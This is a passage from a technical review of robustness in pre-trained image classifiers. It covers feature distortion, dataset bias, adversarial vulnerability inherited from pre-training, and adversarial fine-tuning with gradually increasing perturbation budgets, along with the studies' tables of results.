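$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top B x_i - y_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top .$$

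If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $\nabla_B L\, u = 0$, so the features $Bu$ keep their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. Features along the training directions do change, and the final layer adapts to them. For a shifted input with a large component along $u$, the model therefore applies the updated final layer to old features that the layer no longer suits. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that, when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large, full fine-tuning has a higher OOD error than linear probing, although its ID error is lower.

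The damage is worst early in fine-tuning. A new final layer usually starts with random weights, so its errors are large, and the gradient above passes them to the backbone. Linear probing before full fine-tuning reduces these errors before the backbone starts to train, so its features change little. The proof covers only linear networks, where "perpendicular to every training input" has an exact meaning, but the procedure can be applied to any network and the extra stage takes little compute.

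The new final layer must have caused CLIP's drop in accuracy on shifted data, because the backbone was frozen and its features didn't change. The layer presumably relied on features that predict the class in ImageNet's photographs but not elsewhere. Probing first protects the backbone against feature distortion, but it doesn't stop the final layer from relying on such features.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

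A classifier can fail on shifted data because it extrapolates poorly to images outside the range of its training data, or because it learned a false rule from that data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pre-training can help with the first failure but not the second.

If a classifier that distinguishes gulls from pigeons is fine-tuned only on daytime photographs and tested on photographs taken at night, pre-training on night photographs could supply the missing information about how birds look in the dark. But if nearly every gull in the fine-tuning set stands by water and nearly every pigeon on pavement, the background predicts the label, and fine-tuning rewards the network for using it, whatever its initial weights. At test time, the network then misclassifies a gull on pavement as a pigeon.

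Cohen-Wang and colleagues begin with logistic regression, where gradient descent moves the weights only along directions in which the training inputs have some component, as in the linear network above. The starting weights stay unchanged in every other direction, and those are the directions that matter for extrapolation. Along the training directions, enough fine-tuning overrides the starting weights, so the model learns any bias in the fine-tuning data. Their experiments on synthetic and natural shifts fit the same rule of thumb. So do the wildlife photographs of Miller and colleagues, if the conjecture about viewpoints is right.

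Pre-training and methods for correcting dataset bias address different problems, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that combining them can give a model both benefits. If pre-training supplies the variety, a small and fairly uniform fine-tuning set may be enough, and a few hundred bird photographs are much easier to balance between water and pavement backgrounds than a million.

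## How ordinary pre-trained models fare under attack

Ordinary pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning gives a classifier little or no protection against a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. This is true even when the pre-trained backbone greatly improves accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on OOD data and under attack. Pre-training on more data or without labels significantly raised OOD accuracy, but the gains under attack came from adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on most of the OOD test sets.

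### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Pre-training might even make a model easier to attack. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights with ones that started from ImageNet weights. They used six existing datasets and one of their own, Alphabet, made up of the 26 letters with random shifts and noise. None of the networks in this comparison trained on attacked images.

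Their main attack was PGD-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. They give no unit, but they almost certainly mean 0.5/255, since a budget of half the full pixel range would destroy most images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained from scratch and fully fine-tuned networks. AutoAttack (AA) uses the same budget.

| Dataset | Scratch: clean | Scratch: PGD-10 | Scratch: AA | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: PGD-10 | Fine-tuned: AA |
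|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 5.6 | 89.8 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| NICO | 81.3 | 53.5 | 13.1 | 94.3 | 28.3 | 5.6 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 56.0 | 3.5 | 92.0 | 27.9 | 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 3.5 | 81.3 | 18.6 | 2.5 |
| Food | 74.5 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 78.9 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 95.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Under PGD-10, the fine-tuned networks do worse on all seven datasets, although most have higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, pre-training barely raises clean accuracy and removes nearly all accuracy under attack. Linear probing does even worse, with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet and no more than 10.3% on any dataset.

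Under AutoAttack, pre-training appears much less harmful on most of the photograph datasets, because the networks trained from scratch had little robustness there to begin with. On Flowers, the fine-tuned network is more robust than the one trained from scratch. PGD-10 greatly overestimated the robustness of the from-scratch Flowers network. It left the network with 39.3% accuracy at a budget of 2, while AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 3.5% at a budget of 0.5, so PGD must have missed most of the adversarial examples available to it.

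There is strong evidence that fine-tuned models lack robustness. The evidence that pre-training caused the loss is convincing for CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where the gap remains under AutoAttack, but weaker for the other five datasets.

### Non-robust features

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss by non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. The definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

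$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and "inf" means taking the one that most reduces the feature's usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

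Suppose photographs of cats are on average one level brighter than those of dogs at several thousand scattered pixels, and one level darker at several thousand others. A person wouldn't notice, but a network could still separate the classes well by adding up the differences, because the random variation at individual pixels mostly cancels. An attacker who can change each pixel by four levels can easily reverse the pattern. Ordinary training does not discourage reliance on this pattern, because any feature that predicts the label helps lower the loss.

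Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features by choosing a different class for each training image. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, then labelled it accordingly. A picture that still obviously showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images still classified unmodified test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen classes.

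A second experiment removed non-robust features instead. The researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as a chosen training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on a dataset of these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When the representations came from an ordinary network, the resulting classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

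These experiments don't prove that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since those in the original datasets came from supervised models. A pattern that helps one kind of classifier may not help a model trained on a different task.

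### How fine-tuning inherits the weakness

If a fine-tuned network's weakness comes from ImageNet pre-training, an attack computed on the pre-trained network should still work after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations, fixed patterns that each change the prediction for most images, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. Patterns computed on the pre-trained network greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch for the same tasks.

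The timing also suggests that the fine-tuned network inherited its vulnerability from pre-training. On Alphabet, a universal perturbation computed for the finished fine-tuned network also worked on copies saved throughout fine-tuning, even at the very beginning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. This perturbation looked like noise to a person, while the one for the network trained from scratch contained visible parts of the target letter, such as the edges of an "A".

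Full fine-tuning evidently leaves much of the backbone's weakness in place. The transfer experiment can't establish that all the inherited patterns are useful features in the formal sense, because a network can also inherit a flaw that never helped it classify anything. The linear probe on Alphabet gives some evidence that they are useful. With a frozen ImageNet backbone, it reached 59.6% clean accuracy, far above chance for 26 letters, but 0% under attack.

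Attacks tended to reduce accuracy more when the new dataset was less like ImageNet, though seven datasets give only a rough trend. Larger networks helped somewhat. Average PGD-10 accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for a wide ResNet about eleven times its size.

Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off in the choice of pre-training data. They pre-trained networks on 50,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or ten animal classes in ImageNet, then fine-tuned them to recognise pets. The networks pre-trained on ImageNet had higher clean accuracy (75.9% against 62.9%) but lower accuracy under attack (17.0% against 26.5%). The researchers suggest that a difficult source task may push a network of limited size towards non-robust features. These comparisons used PGD-10, so the differences might shrink under a stronger attack, as they did for most of the photographs above.

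### Supervised, contrastive and masked backbones under one attack

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared Base-size vision transformers trained in five ways. They fine-tuned the self-supervised models on ImageNet for 100 epochs and attacked every model with the same $\ell_\infty$ budgets. BEiT and PeCo are masked models like MAE, but for each hidden patch they predict a code from a learned visual vocabulary instead of the pixels. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

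| Pre-training | Clean | PGD-20, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

None of the five models resists AutoAttack at 1/255, a quarter of the perturbation budget usually used in adversarial training on ImageNet. MAE is the least robust throughout, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its pixel-prediction task. The ranking of the other four depends on the attack. PeCo is more robust than the supervised model under PGD-20 but less robust under AutoAttack.

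Contrastive pre-training is slightly ahead in this comparison but behind supervised training in another. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, also tested Base-size vision transformers on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.25/255, the supervised model kept 47.0% accuracy, the contrastive MoCo-v3 27.9%, and DINO, which does not push different images apart, 51.5%. Under PGD at 1/255, the supervised model kept 27.5%, DINO 14.1% and MoCo-v3 2.4%.

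Different fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement about MoCo-v3. Its clean accuracy was only 76.7% in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, which suggests they used linear probing, where only a new final layer is trained on a frozen backbone. Linear probing was also the less robust option in Zhang's experiments. But the supervised models also differed in robustness despite almost equal clean accuracy, with one keeping 8.8% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 and the other 27.5%. Differences in the supervised training recipe or attack details can evidently matter as much as the choice of pre-training.

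Gupta and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same data augmentation and averaging the results over five runs. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary supervised training and 13.7% with self-supervised contrastive training. It was 24.3% with a supervised contrastive method, which uses labels to avoid pushing apart images of the same class.

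Their explanation is that, without labels, a contrastive method pushes apart images of the same class, such as photographs of different dogs. This leaves more of the dogs near the boundary with other classes, where a small perturbation can push them across. In the supervised contrastive model, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class, compared with 1.19 times in the self-supervised one. The explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100, where the supervised contrastive model was less robust to AutoAttack than a model trained with ordinary supervised learning.

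Even a fair test can rank models misleadingly if it uses only one attack budget. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and attribute the disagreement to the studies' different budgets. They therefore plot accuracy across a range of budgets.

### Why surviving a weak attack proves little

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack can put that limit far too high. Random noise is weak because it doesn't use the model, FGSM because it takes only one gradient step, and a universal perturbation because it has to work on many images at once. A transferred attack, computed on another model, may fail because the two models have different weaknesses. In the table above, MoCo-v3 has 32.1% accuracy at 0.5/255 under PGD-20 but only 7.8% under AutoAttack.

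*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack because faulty evaluations often overestimate robustness. It also welcomes results from adaptive attacks (those designed for a particular defence), especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They tested each with FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise at perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.4% on clean images to between 23.2% and 49.4% under PGD, the lowest and highest accuracies reported for that attack.

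That drop is consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuned models are vulnerable. But the evaluation included no networks trained from scratch, so it can't show whether pre-training contributed. The attack figures also look unreliable. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random noise never exceeded 51.2%, even though the smallest noise budget, 0.001, is about a quarter of one colour level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that faint should barely affect a working classifier.

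At the other extreme, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square. A classifier gives that square only one label, so its true robust accuracy on MNIST can't be much above 10%. Yet MobileNet-V2 kept at least 69.6% accuracy under PGD at every budget, so the attack must have failed, and the recommendation of MobileNet for MNIST has little support.

### One public backbone, many exposed models

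Inherited weaknesses matter most when many developers use the same backbone. An attacker can download a public backbone $g$ and look for a perturbation that moves an image's representation as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; d\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two representations. The attacker needs neither the labels of the new task nor the final layer $h$ that a developer has added. If the developer kept $g$ frozen, $h$ receives the distorted representation and may well predict the wrong class. Full fine-tuning changes $g$, but perhaps not enough to stop the attack, as Zhang's universal perturbations showed.

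Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, measured this risk on ResNet-18 backbones from 11 pre-training methods. Their main attack, AdvEncoder, does not require the attacker to know the pre-training data or the final task. Its effect varied by task. For backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 10/255 reduced average accuracy from 93.3% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 82.6% to 52.0% on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs.

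Their defence, ZePAD, combines three backbones. Two are public ones from different pre-training methods, which the defender fine-tunes on perturbed images. The loss rewards correct classification and also keeps the distances between the perturbed images' representations similar to those between the originals. The third backbone trains only on the defender's own clean images. Each backbone has its own classification head, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the three. If the highest class probability from one head is $m$, its weight is proportional to

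$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}.$$

A head with 90% confidence gets about six times the weight of one with 50%. The idea is that the clean backbone will be more confident on ordinary images and the other two on attacked ones.

ZePAD raised average accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack on CIFAR-10 from 22.4% to 78.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.6%. It also worked when the perturbed training images came from a different dataset. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the defended models kept 73.2% accuracy on STL-10 under attack. Running three backbones increased inference time by about 30% and more than doubled memory use.

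Some of the gain probably comes from using backbones that the attacker did not target. In a test on animal photographs, the undefended model was 35.5% accurate under attack. Combining the three backbones without fine-tuning on perturbed images raised this to 59.4%, and the full defence reached 74.7%.

Lei and colleagues also report a "white-box" test, in which the attacker knows both public backbones. ZePAD kept 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, though its clean accuracy was 1.9 points below the undefended average. But the attacker doesn't know the locally trained backbone or the classification heads, and the attacks don't follow gradients through the whole defended model. The published algorithm generates the perturbed training images once, before fine-tuning, so the backbones are never trained against attacks that adapt to them. ZePAD may be useful against an attacker who has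 only the public backbones, but its robustness to a true white-box attack is unknown.

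## Starting adversarial training from an ordinary pre-trained model

An ordinary pre-trained classifier has almost no adversarial robustness, but its weights can still be a good starting point for adversarial training. On ImageNet, networks that start from these weights end up more accurate and more robust than those that start from random ones. On some small datasets, however, the resulting classifier is only slightly better than guessing. Starting the perturbation budget at zero and raising it gradually prevents much of this failure.

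### The gain on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues compared the two starting points on three kinds of network: ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network; ViT-S, a small vision transformer; and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the uniform layout of a transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention. They trained each network both with its usual first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, and with a "ConvStem", which replaces that layer with several small convolutions.

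Every network was adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs (passes over the training set), using two-step APGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Random cropping was the only augmentation. The pre-trained networks had already been trained to classify the same images without attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack (AA) at 4/255 on 5,000 validation images.

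| Network | Random start: clean | Random start: AA | Pre-trained start: clean | Pre-trained start: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 | 37.1 | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 64.2 | 37.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 | 31.7 | 68.0 | 38.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 62.1 | 33.5 | 69.5 | 41.8 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 | 31.8 | 66.8 | 39.1 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 62.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 44.3 |

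Pre-training raised both clean and robust accuracy for all six networks. Robust accuracy rose by about 4.5 points for the ConvNeXt-T networks and by 7 to 10 points for the others, which are harder to train. Robustness to attacks not used in training usually improved too. For example, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 2 rose from 28.9% to 42.4%. ViT-S with its usual first layer was the exception, losing 1.0 point under $\ell_2$ attacks and 2.5 under $\ell_1$ attacks.

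Ordinary ImageNet models have almost no robustness at this budget, so inherited robustness can't explain these gains. Singh and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model's low clean loss helps in the first stages of adversarial training. A pre-trained network already recognises a school bus, for example, and mainly has to stop relying on features that the attack can reverse, whereas a network with random weights has to learn what a bus looks like from images that the attack has altered.

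The explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't separate it from other differences between the networks. The pre-trained networks had more training in total, and their ordinary training used much stronger augmentation than any used to train the randomly initialised networks. The ablation also tested longer adversarial training only on pre-trained networks, so it is unclear how much randomly initialised networks would have closed the gap with longer training.

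### Heavy augmentation and larger pre-training sets

Heavy augmentation is standard in ordinary ImageNet training. Singh and colleagues used RandAugment (random edits), MixUp (blending two images and their labels), CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) and random erasing. In adversarial training, these methods can make the problem too hard at the start. When Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with these augmentations, the run failed. They also cite earlier work in which vision transformers collapsed under heavy augmentation unless its strength increased gradually.

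When it started from pre-trained weights, ConvNeXt-T could be trained with heavy augmentation from the first epoch. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.6% to 46.5% with the same 50 epochs of training, a slightly larger gain than that from pre-training alone. ViT-S barely improved, from 39.1% to 39.2%. When training was extended to 300 epochs, ViT-S reached 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T reached 48.6%.

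Pre-training therefore helps partly by making a stronger training recipe usable, though there may be other ways to do that. Singh and colleagues mention a larger transformer that another group trained with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, which allowed the learning rate to rise more slowly at first.

Pre-training on a larger dataset did not measurably improve robustness. Singh and colleagues replaced the ImageNet-1k weights with weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. Accuracy under AutoAttack changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50 epochs, and by −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300. With 5,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so these differences mean little.

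### Small datasets where a fixed budget works

The gain also appears when the two stages use different datasets. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from ordinary ImageNet weights and trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They trained ViT-B and Swin-B (a transformer that builds its representation in stages) for 40 epochs, using PGD-10 with a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255.

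On CIFAR-10, ViT-B with random starting weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was underfitting the attacked images rather than overfitting. The pre-trained network fitted them better and was about 20 points more robust. Under AutoAttack, the gain from pre-training averaged about 16 points. ImageNet-21k weights were again no better than ImageNet-1k weights, and here were slightly worse.

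These training curves are more direct evidence that pre-training helps with optimisation than the ImageNet ablation is. They don't show that a low clean loss is the reason, because a new task needs a new final layer, so the network starts with a high loss.

Starting from a pre-trained model also doesn't guarantee stable training. Mo and colleagues found that the gradients of pre-trained transformers could explode at the start of adversarial training. Without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy on both datasets, no better than random guessing among ten classes. With clipping, it reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swin-B trained successfully with or without clipping.

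### Delayed learning of a new task

CIFAR-10 and Imagenette have few classes, and most of them are easy to tell apart. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) covers harder tasks with fewer images per class: 257 categories of everyday objects and clutter (Caltech256), 200 bird species (CUB), 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs), 196 car models (Stanford Cars) and 100 aircraft variants (FGVC-Aircraft).

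The experiments used six ordinary pre-trained backbones: ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and two CLIP models. Each was given a new, randomly initialised final layer, and all the weights were then trained for 50 epochs against seven-step APGD. The trained models were tested against ten-step APGD. In the baseline, the perturbation budget stayed at its target value throughout training.

Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary pre-trained model generally performed poorly in tests with ViT-B and Swin-B, a problem Ngnawé and colleagues call suboptimal transfer. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Even perturbations of 1/255, which are too small to see, lowered it by up to 14 points. One of the worst cases was ViT-B on Aircraft, which finished with 6.4% clean accuracy and 2.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, where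 guessing would give 1%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy began to rise in the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, it stayed near zero at first, and learning began only around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues define this delay as the time until clean validation accuracy exceeds 5%. Larger budgets produced longer delays, and some networks never passed 5%.

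The length of the delay had a correlation above 0.9 with the final loss in accuracy. Some of that correlation is built into the measure, because a network that never passes 5% cannot finish above it. The learning rate may also contribute. It followed a cosine curve and had fallen to about a third of its peak by epoch 30 of 50, so a network that started learning late had fewer epochs left and took smaller steps in them. Longer runs at a fixed budget could show how much of the loss comes from having less time to learn. All the runs stopped at 50 epochs, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

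### Why a large budget can stop learning

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a possible reason for the delay. It proves that adversarial training of a linear model produces a constant classifier, one that ignores the image, if the budget is large enough. For logistic regression, the argument is short. Let the score be $w^\top x$ and the label $y = \pm 1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reduce $y\,w^\top x$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With $\mu = \mathbb{E}[y\,x]$, Jensen's inequality gives

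$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \log\big(1+e^{-w^\top\mu+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

Since $w^\top\mu$ is at most $\|w\|_1\max_i|\mu_i|$, the right-hand side can't fall below $\log 2$ once $\varepsilon \ge \max_i|\mu_i|$. Setting every weight to zero, which ignores the image, already achieves a loss of $\log 2$, so no other weights can do better.

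In the earlier example, the photographs of cats and dogs differ by one level at scattered pixels. If the classes are equally common and differ in no other way on average, each $|\mu_i|$ is at most half a level. A budget of half a level therefore makes the pattern useless to a linear classifier, however many pixels it covers.

Deep networks have no such sharp threshold, but experiments in the same paper showed that large budgets make it harder for them to leave a poor starting region. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) attributes this to small gradients in that region when the budget is large, so the weights hardly move. Its remedy is to train at half the budget for the first epochs and then switch to the full method.

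The loss curves of Ngnawé and colleagues fit this account. For Swin-B on Cars at a fixed budget of 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly fell in the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss was almost equal to it. If an attack barely changes a high loss, the network is probably behaving much like a constant classifier, whose output does not depend on the image.

An ordinary backbone may be especially prone to this because an attack can easily reverse its useful features. At full strength, the attack makes them unreliable before the new final layer has learned to use them. Ngnawé and colleagues propose that a fixed attack budget distorts features the new task needs, but they infer this from accuracy and loss curves and don't measure the features.

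### Epsilon-Scheduling

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task before the attack reaches full strength. For a target budget $\varepsilon_g$, the budget in epoch $t$ is $\varepsilon(t) = \alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] 1 & t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

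They set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ for a run of 50 epochs. Counting from epoch 0, training with a target of 4/255 goes as follows:

1. In epochs 0 to 11 the budget is zero, so this is ordinary full fine-tuning. These epochs need no attack, which also makes them cheaper.
2. From epoch 12 the budget rises by one twenty-fifth of the target per epoch. In epoch 24 it is 1.92/255.
3. From epoch 37 the budget stays at 4/255 for the last 13 epochs.

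The schedule's two turning points are based on measurements. In ordinary fine-tuning of Swin-B on Aircraft, validation accuracy reached 90% of its final value at epoch 11, so $T_1 = 12$ leaves enough time to learn the task. With a fixed budget, learning began around epoch 37 on average, so the schedule keeps the budget below its target until then.

Aircraft is also one of the test datasets, which may slightly favour the schedule on that dataset. But Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the schedule much overall.

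### Expected robustness

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are the two ends of a curve. They don't reveal what happens when an attacker uses a smaller budget than the maximum. To cover the points in between, Ngnawé and colleagues define expected robustness as the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon .$$

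Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ when every test image is attacked with budget $\varepsilon$. In practice, this accuracy is measured at steps of 1/255 and the points are joined with straight lines. A target of 4/255 requires five measurements, with the two end points counting half as much as the three in the middle.

In an invented example, model A has accuracies of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40% at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 255, and model B has 65, 62, 58, 52 and 45%. A's expected robustness is 60% and B's is 56.75%, so A is the better choice if every budget in the range is equally likely. A defender who expects every attacker to use the full budget would do better with B, which is more robust at that budget. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that users can weight the budgets differently to match the threat they expect.

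### What the schedule gains and what it costs

The table gives averages over the six backbones at a target of 4/255, in per cent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten-step APGD, and expected robustness (ER) uses the same attack.

| Dataset | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Fixed: ER | Scheduled: clean | Scheduled: robust | Scheduled: ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 69.2 | 29.8 | 49.7 |
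| Cars | 25.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 82.4 | 45.3 | 65.3 |
| Dogs | 46.0 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 70.8 | 21.5 | 45.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 47.2 | 23.6 | 35.1 | 77.4 | 34.6 | 56.6 |
| Caltech | 65.4 | 43.0 | 54.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 | 65.7 |

The schedule helped most where the fixed budget had failed. On Aircraft, it raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 6.4% to 58.6% and its robust accuracy from 2.8% to 13.2%. The resulting model is usable on clean images but still misclassifies most attacked ones.

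Clean accuracy and expected robustness rose in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, but robust accuracy fell in nine. For ViT-B on Dogs, for example, clean accuracy rose from 56.4% to 70.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. Expected robustness still rose, from 36.9% to 41.6%, because the gains at small budgets outweighed the loss at the largest one.

All nine losses, the largest of which was 5.3 points, were on Dogs, CUB and Caltech. In each case, training with the fixed budget had already reached at least 56% clean accuracy. It seems that replacing most full-strength training with weaker attacks can reduce robustness somewhat where full-strength training already works.

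At a target of 8/255, the fixed budget failed more often and the schedule had a clearer advantage. The schedule raised robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations, and one of the other three was practically a tie. On Cars, it raised average clean accuracy from 4.7% to 77.3% and robust accuracy from 2.5% to 28.5%.

Ten-step APGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so Ngnawé and colleagues repeated a few evaluations with AutoAttack. At 4/255, the scheduled Swin-B's robust accuracy fell only from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from using a weak attack, at least for Swin-B. Individual figures are less certain than the general pattern. For Swin-B on Cars at a fixed 8/255, two tables in the paper give different clean accuracies, 13.2% and 6.5%.

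The schedule can also change which backbone scores best. With a fixed budget of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt averaged 14.4% robust accuracy over the five datasets, compared with 37.6% for the supervised ConvNeXt. With the schedule, the CLIP model averaged 49.1% and the supervised model 45.7%. A benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning, such as *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, may therefore rank backbones partly by how well they suit its training schedule.

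### Which part of the schedule matters

Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the schedule for Swin-B on Cars. The table shows some of the results at a target of 4/255, again under ten-step APGD.

| Budget during the 50 epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| Random between zero and full, redrawn each epoch | 70.9 | 35.3 |
| Zero until epoch 12, then full | 1.9 | 1.4 |
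| Steady rise from epoch 0 to 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| Zero until epoch 5, full from epoch 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| Zero until epoch 12, full from epoch 37 (the main schedule) | 84.7 | 43.2 |

Starting with weak attacks and ending with strong ones works better than using the same average strength in random order. The random budget and the main schedule both average half the target budget over 50 epochs, but the schedule gives higher clean and robust accuracy. The difference is much larger on Aircraft, where Swin-B reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy with the schedule but only 30.1% and 7.9% with random budgets.

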